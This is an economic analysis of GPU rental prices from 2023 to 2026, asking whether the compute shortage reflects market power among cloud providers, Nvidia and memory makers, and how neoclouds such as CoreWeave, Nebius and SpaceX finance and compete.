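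| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Composite H100 index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

### From the 2023 rush to the 2026 shortage

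H100 rental prices started at about $4.70 an hour in 2023 and passed $8 in the rush that followed, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. Holmes and Gardizy reported in *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google* (The Information, 2023) that the big cloud providers were limiting how much customers could rent and that some customers had waited months. Buyers who could commit for a year paid only about $3 an hour.

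One-year prices then fell for more than two years. By October 2025 the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range was $1.70, 44% below its level in early 2023. The price then rose 38% in five months, to $2.35 by March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling, because the new Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. The composite index hardly moved over those five months. From February, providers had no on-demand H100s left, so almost nobody could rent at the advertised prices.

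Spot prices fell early in the year, while one-year contracts were getting more expensive, and then rose sharply. Ornn, a start-up that publishes rental prices and brokers short-term deals, recorded H100 and B200 rents falling to about 23% below their January level. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported in April that Ornn's B200 price had risen from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks, and noted that jumps tended to coincide with major AI model launches. By May, Ornn's H100 price had risen 63% in a month, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*.

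Changes within one index mean more than differences between indices. Silicon Data, a competitor of Ornn, reported a B200 price of just under $5 an hour in January, about twice Ornn's figure for early March. By August, Silicon Data's B200 price was $5.50 to $5.80, and its H100 price had risen from just under $2 in January to near $3, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

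Prices rose again between July and October. On October 1, Nebius raised its hourly list prices from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100, from $7.15 to $8.50 for the B200 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for the newer B300 (Asianet Newsable, 2026). CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). These two increases compound to 37.5% and followed a rise of about 20% in the spring.

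In September CoreWeave (2026) announced contracts of three to six months at about $40 million a year per megawatt. If the chips are GB300s, with about 480 to the megawatt, the customer pays about $9.50 per GPU-hour, the same as Nebius's new list price for a B300. The short seller Jim Chanos calculates that CoreWeave's average revenue is only $9.2 million per megawatt. Some of the gap probably comes from machines that had just started earning, but much of it must come from older, longer contracts at lower prices. A lab with a five-year contract from 2025 therefore avoids most of the recent price increases that a new lab has to pay.

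The latest widely reported figures come from an October blog post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which used Ornn's data, but news outlets report them differently. Asianet Newsable reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143%, 111% and 54%, plus 9% for the much older A100.

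According to Asianet Newsable, a16z used the 9% to 143% range to measure how far current rents exceed what they would be if chips lost their value evenly over six years. iXBT may have confused this with the rise in rents. But if the comparison starts from January's rents, a rent that has risen 160% must be more than 160% above the declining baseline, which is outside that range. Either way, H200 and B200 rents more than doubled in under ten months, while H100 rents rose by between a third and a little over a half.

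Some of these firms have a financial interest in the numbers. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that a16z's crypto arm led Ornn's first big funding round, and that two large exchanges, CME and ICE, plan futures contracts based on Silicon Data's and Ornn's indices. US regulators had not approved either plan by November, and have asked for comments on compute futures. If trading begins, the price for 2028 delivery will be a useful guide to how long traders expect the shortage to last. Two investors told Newcomer that they had turned down deals in this business partly because they weren't sure the shortage would last.

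### Who has to wait

In spring 2026, many companies willing to pay for chips couldn't get any, so price alone wasn't deciding who got them. *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* (Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo, The Information, 2026) reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their internal teams or to bigger customers. Smaller firms had to scramble for the remaining servers at higher prices, even when they had money from leading investors. Hemant Taneja, who runs the investment firm General Catalyst, surveyed founders about whether they could get compute.

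Several outlets retold this story and added details. Wallstreetcn's *算力 “阶级森严”?* (2026) names Amazon alongside Microsoft and says some start-ups began building their own capacity. Digital Today adds that the clouds were limiting smaller customers because large AI developers such as Anthropic wanted so much more. It also reports that Krea, a start-up that makes image-generation models, had leased several hundred Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour. A company whose lease ended that April would have been seeking a new one when Ornn's spot price was near $5.

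Suppliers also set minimum orders. According to SemiAnalysis, some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers, which usually hold eight GPUs. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) notes that CoreWeave raised its minimum contract from one year to three. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a customer renting one eight-GPU server would have to commit about $494,000 instead of $165,000. For a start-up with 18 months of cash, the larger commitment may matter more than the hourly price. Nebius co-founder Roman Chernin recalled at a panel held by The Information that start-ups signed three- and four-year deals in the previous shortage without knowing whether they would survive that long.

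Customers with contracts faced sharp price increases at renewal. Baseten runs AI models for other businesses. Its head, Tuhin Srivastava, said in June that cloud suppliers had told the company to expect its rent for B200 chips to rise 94% in October, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026).

The largest labs were short of compute as well. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute", and that Anthropic tightened its usage limits in March. So the clouds were not keeping compute plentiful for a few favoured labs. A lab with billions of dollars to commit could still get more compute than a start-up that wanted 500 GPUs for six months.

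### A shortage among 100 sellers

Suppose 100 companies each own 1,000 GPUs, and a GPU costs $0.60 an hour to run. At a rental price of $2.00 an hour, customers want all 100,000 GPUs, and they want 25,000 fewer for each dollar the price rises. Then AI agents catch on, and customers want twice as many GPUs at every price. At $2.00 they now want 200,000, but only 100,000 exist. The price rises to $4.00, where customers again want 100,000. The rental price has doubled even though the sellers haven't colluded and every GPU is running.

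None of the 100 companies could profit by withholding GPUs to raise the price. If one of them switched off 100 of its 1,000 GPUs, the market price would rise by a fifth of a cent per GPU-hour. The company would gain about $1.80 an hour on its other 900 GPUs but lose about $340 an hour on the idle ones.

Now suppose one company owns all 100,000 GPUs. Before the boom, its most profitable price is $3.30. At that price, 32,500 GPUs are idle, but the company earns about $182,000 an hour after running costs, compared with $140,000 if it rents out every GPU at $2.00. After the boom, its most profitable choice is to rent out every GPU at $4.00. At $4.50, it would lose a quarter of its sales and earn less.

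| | 100 owners | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $2.00, no idle GPUs | $3.30, 32,500 idle |
| After the boom | $4.00, no idle GPUs | $4.00, no idle GPUs |

In this example, the shortage completely hides a monopolist that is easy to spot when demand is weak. The fall in rents from 2023 to late 2025 is therefore better evidence than the rise since then, and it counts against market power. Even a monopolist might have cut the price somewhat as better chips arrived, but SemiAnalysis describes several neoclouds bidding against one another in those years to keep their machines busy.

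The result depends on how customers react to price. If they hardly react, a single owner would leave GPUs idle even in a shortage. SemiAnalysis thinks demand is fairly insensitive to price for now, because AI tools are worth many times what they cost to run. So owners could still have some market power in the current shortage, and other evidence is needed to tell whether they do. Owners with market power may hold capacity back, earn high returns for years, turn away customers who would pay the going price, or keep new suppliers out.

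### CoreWeave's remark about holding back

In November 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers that day but was choosing to hold some back (Gulf News, 2026). On its face, this is what a firm with market power would do.

Intrator probably didn't mean that machines were sitting idle, however. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave boosts 2026 spending plan* (2026) reports that in August he had described the company's near-term capacity as effectively sold out. Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity* quotes him as saying on the November call that CoreWeave had "10x as much qualified demand as available capacity through the end of 2027". That capacity includes clusters due to open over the following year, and a company loses nothing by waiting to sign a customer for a cluster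 that isn't running yet.

When prices are rising fast, even a tiny seller might leave a working GPU idle for a while. Suppose it can sign a three-year contract today at $4.00 an hour, or wait a month and sign at $4.40. Waiting costs about $2,900 in lost rent but brings in about $10,500 more over the contract. The seller can profit this way without any influence over the market price, as long as it correctly predicts where the price is going.

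CoreWeave would profit from holding chips back to raise prices only if the rent on its other chips rose enough to cover the loss. It has about 8% of the chips in the narrowest rental market that the ownership data support. If it idled 1% of that market's supply, at a rent of $4.00 and a running cost of $0.60, the market price would have to rise by about 12% for it to break even. A cloud with 30% of the chips would need a rise of only about 3%. If demand is as insensitive to price as SemiAnalysis thinks, idling 1% of supply could raise the price by 3%, so the big clouds deserve more suspicion than CoreWeave does.

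The big clouds don't appear to be restricting supply, though. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) puts the four largest companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at nearly $740 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. The clouds could still reduce the rental supply by using more chips themselves, as Microsoft reportedly did in the spring. This raises rents for everyone else in the short run, but the cloud gives up the rent on every chip it takes, which is expensive unless it has a good use for the chips.

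### Returns on a cluster

Scarcity rents shrink when new supply catches up, but a firm with lasting market power can earn unusually high returns for many years. Short-term returns on the newest chips are now very high. A GB300 rack costs about $3.99 million, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited by Akash Network (2026), which runs a marketplace for computing. Renting out the rack's 72 GPUs around the clock at $9.50 an hour each, Nebius's price for a B300, would bring in about $6 million a year. That would cover the price of the rack in eight months, not counting the cost of the building, power and staff.

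Owners earn far less on the long contracts that frontier labs sign. SemiAnalysis estimated in April that most of these contracts gave the neocloud an annual percentage return in the teens. That is good but not extraordinary for a company that borrows heavily and depends on a few customers.

CoreWeave's overall returns are low. Its results (2026) show that operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was 6% of revenue, less than it paid in interest. Chanos, who profits if the share price falls, estimates its pre-tax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%. The company emphasizes an adjusted margin of 62%, which excludes the falling value of its chips, one of the largest costs in the business.

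CoreWeave's returns may well improve. It has doubled its active power since January, so many of its clusters have had little time to earn anything, and Világgazdaság's *Csúcson a csipbérleti díjak* (2026) reports that margins on its new contracts are 5 to 10 percentage points higher than on earlier ones. Better margins during a shortage could still be scarcity rent, and would suggest market power only if they lasted after supply caught up with demand.

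The big cloud providers don't publish their returns on accelerators. Digital Today reports that higher GPU prices have significantly improved their profits, but one would expect that in a shortage whether or not they compete.

### Turning away customers who would pay

A supplier with no free chips has to turn people away, even if they offer more than the going rate. Shanghai Metals Market, which tracks GPU rents in China, gives an example in *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. In September a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a three-month rental, 15% above the highest rent in the firm's index, and found no supply. China is unusual because of US export controls on advanced chips, but SemiAnalysis found a similar shortage in March, when it became almost impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s for any length of time.

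Start-ups usually want fewer chips for a shorter time and are more likely to go bankrupt, so even a cloud with no financial stake in any lab would put them behind Anthropic. It would be more suspicious if a cloud with spare chips refused a lab that offered the same price, contract length and prepayment as the customers it accepted, but a waiting list isn't evidence of that.

Microsoft's reported preference for its internal teams fits the pattern of exclusion somewhat better, because those chips did exist. But a cloud provider in a competitive market would do the same if its own products earned more from a chip than renting it out would. The preference would be anticompetitive if Microsoft's own use were worth less than the rent and Microsoft accepted the loss to hold back a rival. Only the company's internal accounts could show that. The bigger customers that cloud providers favour include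 OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs that compete most directly with the providers' own models.

### Keeping new suppliers out

Anyone who wants to become a supplier faces long delays. Srivastava said in June that a buyer of 1,000 GPUs would wait 12 to 15 months for delivery. When memory prices jumped in January, server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, according to SemiAnalysis. This kept supply off the market, but the operators held back because the projects no longer looked profitable, not because they hoped to raise rents.

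Labs also leave fewer chips for newcomers when they renew contracts on old H100 and H200 clusters. Each renewal is an ordinary business decision by a lab that needs chips, but it still hurts the lab's smaller rivals. None of these delays shows that the clouds are keeping competitors out, since the clouds face most of them too.

### Where the shortage starts

A new cluster needs chips, memory and a building with power, and which of these is scarce has changed over time. In November 2025 Intrator said there was plenty of power and the main problem was a lack of powered shells, which are buildings with electricity and a finished exterior but no equipment inside (Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*). A year later, by his account, nearly all of CoreWeave's power was online or had its permits. Other companies may be worse off, since a grid connection can take years.

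Chip supply depends mainly on Nvidia, which has more than 80% of its market, and TSMC, which has close to 100% of its own. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC's capacity is tight for N3, one of its most advanced manufacturing processes. TSMC also does much of the next step, which is putting the processor and its stacks of fast memory into a single package.

Memory has become one of the scarcest inputs. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two common types were heading towards four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Akash Network cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that server memory prices will keep rising through the second half of 2027. Three companies make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and one of them, SK hynix, recently had an operating margin of 76%, according to Wing VC.

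These costs raise the rental price of old chips only indirectly. A company that bought an H100 in 2023 doesn't pay more for it when memory prices rise, but it can charge more because new chips are late and expensive, so customers bid for the old ones. The costs affect new chips directly. Morgan Stanley expects a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, to cost $7.8 million, nearly twice as much as a GB300 rack. Spread over five years of constant use, the hardware would cost $2.47 per GPU per hour, up from $1.27, although each new chip also does more work.

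The difference in margins supports the view that cloud companies compete while the bottleneck is upstream. CoreWeave's operating margin is 6%, and its suppliers' margins are far higher. Suppliers' high margins can also be scarcity rents, and SK hynix's may shrink when memory makers finish new factories. But memory makers have colluded before, and Jackson and Hogg include that cartel among their case studies.

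Nvidia is the stronger candidate for market power. Its gross margin was already above 70% in 2025, when H100 rents were still falling and neoclouds were competing for customers. In the example with a single owner, the monopolist was easiest to spot in a period like that. Part of Nvidia's margin is a return on years of research, and demand was stronger for its newest chips than for older ones, but scarcity in the rental market can't explain the whole margin.

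### Who gets chips first

If the shortage starts with chips and memory, forcing cloud providers to serve everyone would change who gets compute without creating any more. Those who worry about the providers' power can reply that chipmakers serve their largest buyers first, so the shortage gives cloud providers power over everyone served after them.

Nvidia's pricing makes an early place in the queue for its chips very valuable. The Information reported, according to Akash Network, that Nvidia systems shipping from early 2027 will cost about 17% more, whereas B200 rents more than doubled in 2026. Nvidia is leaving much of the gain to the companies that receive its chips. A cloud company that bought racks at the old price can rent them out at the higher rates, but a company still waiting for chips can't. Nvidia's choice of who receives chips early also determines who gets the extra profit from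 the shortage.

The largest clouds say that they can't get enough capacity either. Tunguz (2026) quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in the summer that the company was still short of supply, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that he expected Amazon to fall short of demand through 2027. Executives like to tell investors that demand exceeds supply, and a company can be short of chips while receiving more than anyone else. Still, these remarks don't fit the idea that a few clouds are leaving spare machines unused.

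Smaller cloud companies can also get new chips early. CoreWeave already had several Vera Rubin racks working for customers in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia owns nearly 13% of CoreWeave and recently announced a $500 billion programme to finance AI infrastructure with several large financial firms, according to Világgazdaság. Early access may therefore depend on whether Nvidia wants to support a company, rather than on whether the company is a hyperscaler or a neocloud.

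A long shortage could do more harm than a short one, even if nobody exploits it. Tunguz reports that Bank of America expects demand for compute to exceed supply through 2029. If so, a lab founded in 2027 might spend its first three years behind larger customers at every supplier, because each supplier has sound commercial reasons to serve it last.

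## Whether new suppliers can enter and stay independent

A shortage that lasts for years gives outsiders a reason to start renting out chips and the time to do it. Many already have. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) lists a shoemaker, a whiskey importer and a television production company among the newcomers. But a newcomer puts pressure on the big clouds only if it can build clusters that a frontier lab would use and can sell them to someone other than the big clouds.

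### How a neocloud starts

Neoclouds pay for their clusters mostly with borrowed money. Burch and Margulies describe an arrangement that works roughly like this:

1. The neocloud finds a building with enough power and cooling.
2. It signs an offtake contract with a customer, usually on take-or-pay terms, so the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips.
3. It sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to hold the contract and the chips.
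4. That company borrows against the contract and buys the chips.
5. The customer's payments repay the loan. If the neocloud defaults, the lenders can take over the special-purpose vehicle and collect the payments themselves.

Chips lose value quickly, so lenders give them little weight as collateral and care more about whether the supplier's customer can pay. A supplier can easily get a $100 million loan if its customer is a Fortune 500 company, but the loan stalls if the customer is a young start-up.

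Many customers won't sign with a new neocloud until they have seen the chips installed. But the neocloud needs a loan to buy the chips, and lenders require a signed customer first. New neoclouds that do find a lender pay 11% or more in interest, compared with about 9% for established ones.

New suppliers can take longer to arrange power than financing. In June 2026, data centres that lease space to other companies were almost all full in the United States and Canada, and utilities were quoting four to seven years for a grid connection. Former cryptocurrency miners have an advantage because they already own buildings with power. Other newcomers look for small amounts of spare power that the largest companies ignore, such as two megawatts at a waste-to-energy plant. Two megawatts can run about 1,000 GB300s, or 1% of the number of chips OpenAI used for Astra. A neocloud of that size can serve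 a hospital or a start-up, but it is too small to provide a frontier lab with a training cluster.

Burch and Margulies found chips easier to get. A buyer could order new B300 servers with a deposit of 10% to 20% and receive them in 8 to 16 weeks. The same month, Baseten's Tuhin Srivastava put the wait for 1,000 GPUs at 12 to 15 months. Small orders may have been filled much faster than large ones, which would mean fast delivery helps only the smallest newcomers.

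### CoreWeave's growth and its debts

CoreWeave overcame the difficulty new suppliers face in borrowing early on. After its $2.3 billion loan in 2023, it raised $7.5 billion in 2024 and another $8.5 billion in March 2026, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. Its effective interest rates fell from 15% on the first of its chip-backed loans to 7% on the newest, according to a quarterly filing (CoreWeave, 2026). A subsidiary took out the newest loan, and if it defaults, the lenders can claim the subsidiary's assets but, with limited exceptions, not the parent company's.

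In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion, nearly 2.7 times as much as a year earlier, and customers had signed contracts for another $132.5 billion. But it paid $846 million in interest, which was 23% of its revenue and about four times its operating income of $207 million, and it lost $709 million overall, according to CoreWeave's *Disciplined Growth at Scale Drives Record Third Quarter Revenue and Expanding Margins* (2026).

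CoreWeave had almost certainly not started to pay off its debt by the end of September, even though CNA (2026) puts the debt at $46.9 billion on that date and other reports gave more than $50 billion for June. ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026) splits the June figure into $35.1 billion of debt and $16.5 billion of leases. If the September figure leaves out leases, debt rose by about a third in three months, which would fit with CoreWeave's capital spending of $14.5 billion in the quarter.

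CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts* reports that Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, argued in an October memo that signed contracts more than cover the company's debt. At CoreWeave's adjusted margin of 62%, which excludes interest and the falling value of its chips, $132.5 billion of revenue would yield about $82 billion, leaving about $35 billion after it repaid $47 billion of debt. But CoreWeave still has to buy many of the chips it has promised to customers, and it expects capital spending of at least $37 billion in 2026 alone. So the contracts cover its current debt but not the cost of everything it must build to fulfil them.

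The buildings are a longer commitment than the chips. In March, CoreWeave's existing leases had an average of 11 years left, and it had signed another $40.7 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, with terms of 5 to 16 years. Labs often sign contracts for four or five years. To keep paying rent after those contracts end, CoreWeave will need to renew them or find new customers, and chips may no longer be scarce by then.

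### SpaceX's unplanned cloud business

SpaceX became a supplier without first having to find a customer, because xAI had built the Colossus clusters in Memphis to train its own Grok models and SpaceX acquired them along with the company. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of about $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 830% more than a year earlier, according to Business Today (2026). That was more than half of SpaceX's total revenue and about twice CoreWeave's revenue.

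The division also includes Grok and the social network X. But Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that its AI income comes mainly from renting capacity to developers such as Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI.

Anthropic is by far the largest of these customers. SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue to a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI division's revenue. Infobae reports that Google pays about $920 million a month. At that rate, Google would have provided 19% of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter, but no customer apart from Anthropic provided more than 16.6%, so Google probably did not pay the full rate for the whole quarter.

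Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, including about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. But it can end either of its two contracts with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

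A neocloud would struggle to borrow against such a contract, because the customer could leave long before the neocloud had repaid the loan. SpaceX could accept these terms because the clusters already existed and it earns money from rockets and its Starlink satellite service. The terms give Anthropic a lot of bargaining power, because it can move within months if another cloud company makes a better offer. SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else while the shortage lasts, but very few customers could replace $37 billion a year.

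SpaceX's success is good evidence that a new supplier can reach frontier scale quickly. It is weaker evidence that others can follow, because few companies have a giant cluster that they are willing to rent to rival labs. Renting out Colossus also moved existing chips from one lab to others without adding to the world's supply.

### Nebius and the rest

Burch and Margulies name CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN as suppliers that a customer can trust to deliver 50 megawatts next year. Nebius is a Dutch company that split from the Russian technology firm Yandex in 2024. Below these leaders, there are many small newcomers but few medium-sized firms, and very few newcomers have grown quickly.

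Neocloud revenue reached $9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, up 223% from a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by CIO Dive. Gartner expects neoclouds to earn 20% of AI cloud revenue by 2030.

Chip counts are a better guide than revenue to how much computing power neoclouds can offer. CoreWeave owned 4.3% of the world total at the end of 2025 and, by one estimate, was larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, so all 16 together owned between 4.3% and 8.6%. Including smaller firms, neoclouds probably owned 5% to 10%. xAI's chips, which SpaceX now owns and partly rents out, would add about 3 percentage points.

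The 16 neoclouds owned up to 15% of the chips held by them and the four big clouds combined. Their share of the chips that labs can rent is higher, because the big clouds keep some of theirs for their own use. That is enough capacity to give a lab a real alternative to the big clouds, provided those clouds haven't already rented it.

### How much of it the big clouds rent

Microsoft rented most of CoreWeave's capacity in 2025. Microsoft accounted for 35% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 67% in 2025, according to CoreWeave's annual report in *Wiki/Primary documents*. If CoreWeave had at least half of the 16 firms' chips, and revenue roughly tracks capacity, Microsoft was renting at least a third of their combined capacity. The share may be higher, because Microsoft also has deals with other neoclouds.

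Saari and Wu (2026), in *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, conclude that many of the largest neoclouds serve as "overflow capacity" for the hyperscalers they mean to compete with. They cite a 2025 calculation that CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda would have had only $1 billion in combined revenue without Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. But that list mixes different kinds of customers. Microsoft is a competing cloud company that controls the clusters it rents from CoreWeave, while OpenAI is a lab that bypasses the big clouds when it rents directly, as competition is supposed to allow.

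CoreWeave has been moving towards direct sales. OpenAI has committed to pay it about $22 billion across several contracts, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Meta has committed $35 billion. Because Meta has no cloud division, its contract takes capacity off the market without giving a rival seller control of it.

Alpha Spread (2025) reports that the largest customer's share of CoreWeave's signed contracts fell from 85% at the start of 2025 to no more than 35% in November. Revenue changes more slowly, since it comes from contracts signed earlier. CoreWeave's two largest customers still provided about 65% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

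Smaller neoclouds may have less choice. In November 2025 Microsoft signed a $9.7 billion deal with IREN. *$90 Billion In Bonds Adds To AI Market Pressure* (Faye, 2025) quotes the investment analyst Eric Bleeker, who said that hyperscalers often make these deals because they get such good terms, and that IREN could struggle if its borrowing costs rose. Neoclouds' bargaining position has improved since then because customers are now competing for chips. But in the autumn of 2026 Microsoft tightened its oversight of projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale while it concentrated on expanding its own data centres. If Microsoft no longer needs outside capacity, neoclouds that built data centres to supply it will have a problem.

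Hyperscalers also support neoclouds that they don't rent from directly. Saari and Wu think Google promised to take capacity from Fluidstack, a London-based neocloud, partly to persuade it to use Google's TPUs. Such a guarantee helps a newcomer borrow but also gives the guarantor some influence over what the newcomer builds.

### Nvidia's guarantee

Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips, owns nearly 13% of the company and has promised to rent any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes the agreement, a September 2025 order with an initial value of $6.3 billion that runs until April 2032.

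The guarantee was large when the companies signed it but is now small compared with CoreWeave's business. The $6.3 billion order averages about $1 billion a year, while CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with revenue running at $20 billion to $21 billion a year. Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee during a shortage, and if $6.3 billion is also the most it has to pay, the guarantee would replace only about 5% of that revenue.

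Nvidia's guarantee to CoreWeave would matter more in a glut. A cloud company with idle chips would normally cut its prices until someone rented them, as several neoclouds did in 2025. CoreWeave would have less reason to do so if Nvidia were paying for the idle chips. The guarantee helps CoreWeave survive as a competitor, but it could weaken price competition when labs would benefit most from lower prices.

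CoreWeave would find it hard to leave Nvidia. CoreWeave states in its filing that its customers' contracts specify Nvidia GPUs, and that it has no long-term agreements that guarantee supply or payment terms. Nvidia could therefore serve another cloud first, or raise its prices, at short notice. Nvidia has a reason not to, because it wants strong customers that don't design their own chips, but CoreWeave has no contractual right to chips if that strategy changes.

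Many alternative cloud providers, or neoclouds, are independent of the hyperscalers partly because they depend on Nvidia. About 78% of the 19 providers that Saari and Wu studied had a strategic partnership with Nvidia, which in some cases included an investment. Nvidia also runs a marketplace that competes with neoclouds for some customers, and its frequent new chips reduce the value of the older ones neoclouds are still paying for.

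### Who could still borrow

In October 2026 investors became much less willing to lend to neoclouds. In June CoreWeave had sold bonds with a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October their price had fallen so far that a new buyer would earn about 15% a year, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*.

The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default also rose sharply, peaking at nearly $12 a year for every $100 of debt. Lenders are commonly assumed to recover $40 of every $100 after a default, which leaves the insurer to cover the other $60. On that assumption, a $12 premium implies a 20% chance of default each year, or more than 60% over five years. The real chance is probably lower, since insurers also charge for taking the risk, but lenders can see the same prices and are likely to ask for more interest.

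Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, investors and others in the business for *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, and all of them said raising money for data centres had become significantly harder in just a few months. One worry was that customers could cancel if a project ran late, and a hedge fund turned down a deal because the customer could leave after a three-month delay. In September, Oracle had issued a notice seeking to defer payments if a huge data centre in New Mexico opened late.

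Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) reports that investors pulled back from chip loans in particular because they feared the loans would outlast the chips' useful life. The chief executive of Ares Management, a large investment firm, said it would stay out of such loans because he didn't know how to judge how fast the chips would lose value.

Interest rates now differ widely between borrowers. The table shows the effect of each rate on a company that borrows the full price of a GB300, about $55,000, and repays it in equal annual instalments over five years.

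| Borrower or type of debt, autumn 2026 | Yearly rate | Repayments per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies with strong credit ratings | About 6% | $1.50 |
| Highest-rated data-centre bonds | About 7% | $1.54 |
| $5 billion loan to Volta, a neocloud | Over 11% | $1.71 or more |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | About 15% | $1.89 |

Even at a 15% cost of capital, a neocloud would pay only about 40 cents an hour more than a hyperscaler. That hardly matters to a company renting out a GB300 for a few months at $9.50 an hour, but it matters much more on the long contracts that frontier labs sign. SemiAnalysis estimated in April that most of these contracts earned the neocloud a yearly return in the teens. If a contract returns 13%, a neocloud with a 15% cost of capital could lose money on it, while a hyperscaler with a 6% cost of capital would still make a good profit. Loans secured on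 chips and contracts cost less than 15%, and newer contracts pay better, but hyperscalers still have a large advantage.

Some neoclouds couldn't sell bonds on terms they would accept. Nebius failed to sell a high-yield bond in September and instead took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup in October, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay đầu tư hạ tầng*. Xataka's *El nuevo cuello de botella de la IA no son los chips* reports that Nscale postponed its stock-market listing until December because potential lenders for its Anthropic data centre wanted tougher terms.

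Lenders have begun to distinguish between lending to a data-centre landlord and lending to its tenant, so a strong customer no longer guarantees a cheap loan. The cost of debt tied to a site that the data-centre operator QTS built for Microsoft has risen since April, while Microsoft's own borrowing costs have barely changed.

SpaceX may be in a better position because it has income from outside AI. Elon Musk wrote on X that debt markets had almost completely cut off companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, and predicted mass failures among the more than 200 neoclouds. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with them. In November, Goldman Sachs and Apollo were offering investors $40 billion of financing for SpaceX's chips, the largest deal of its kind. If they can sell it on good terms, income from outside the AI business will be a big advantage for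 a new supplier.

CoreWeave has responded by turning to customers and suppliers for funding. Its finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Instead, Intrator expects customer prepayments and support from hardware partners such as Nvidia to cover most of next year's spending. About $9 billion of prepayments and deposits should arrive within three months. This makes CoreWeave less dependent on the bond market, but more dependent on Nvidia and on customers that can afford to pay before their clusters are ready.

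The credit market is still partly open. By September 2026, AI companies had raised $466 billion of debt that year, more than four times as much as a year earlier. But a squeeze lasting several years would leave most new construction to companies that can pay for it from other income, which would favour the hyperscalers and perhaps SpaceX.

### Competitors or subcontractors

Those who think new suppliers keep the large clouds' prices in check can point to how quickly CoreWeave and SpaceX have added capacity. Amazon or Google now risks losing Anthropic's business to suppliers with hundreds of megawatts if it overcharges. Microsoft rents many of CoreWeave's existing chips, but a lab looking for capacity wants the next cluster, which CoreWeave can sell to someone else. CoreWeave had 1.7 gigawatts in use in September and contracts for 4.6 gigawatts. Microsoft's rentals also suggest that it doesn't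 control the supply, since it wouldn't need to rent so much from smaller rivals if it did.

Those who see the entrants as subcontractors can reply that lenders strongly influence who gets the next cluster. A neocloud can borrow far more cheaply to build for Meta or Microsoft than for a promising new lab, so new suppliers tend to add capacity for customers that already have plenty of it. Those customers can also leave once their own data centres are ready, while the neocloud still has to repay its loans.

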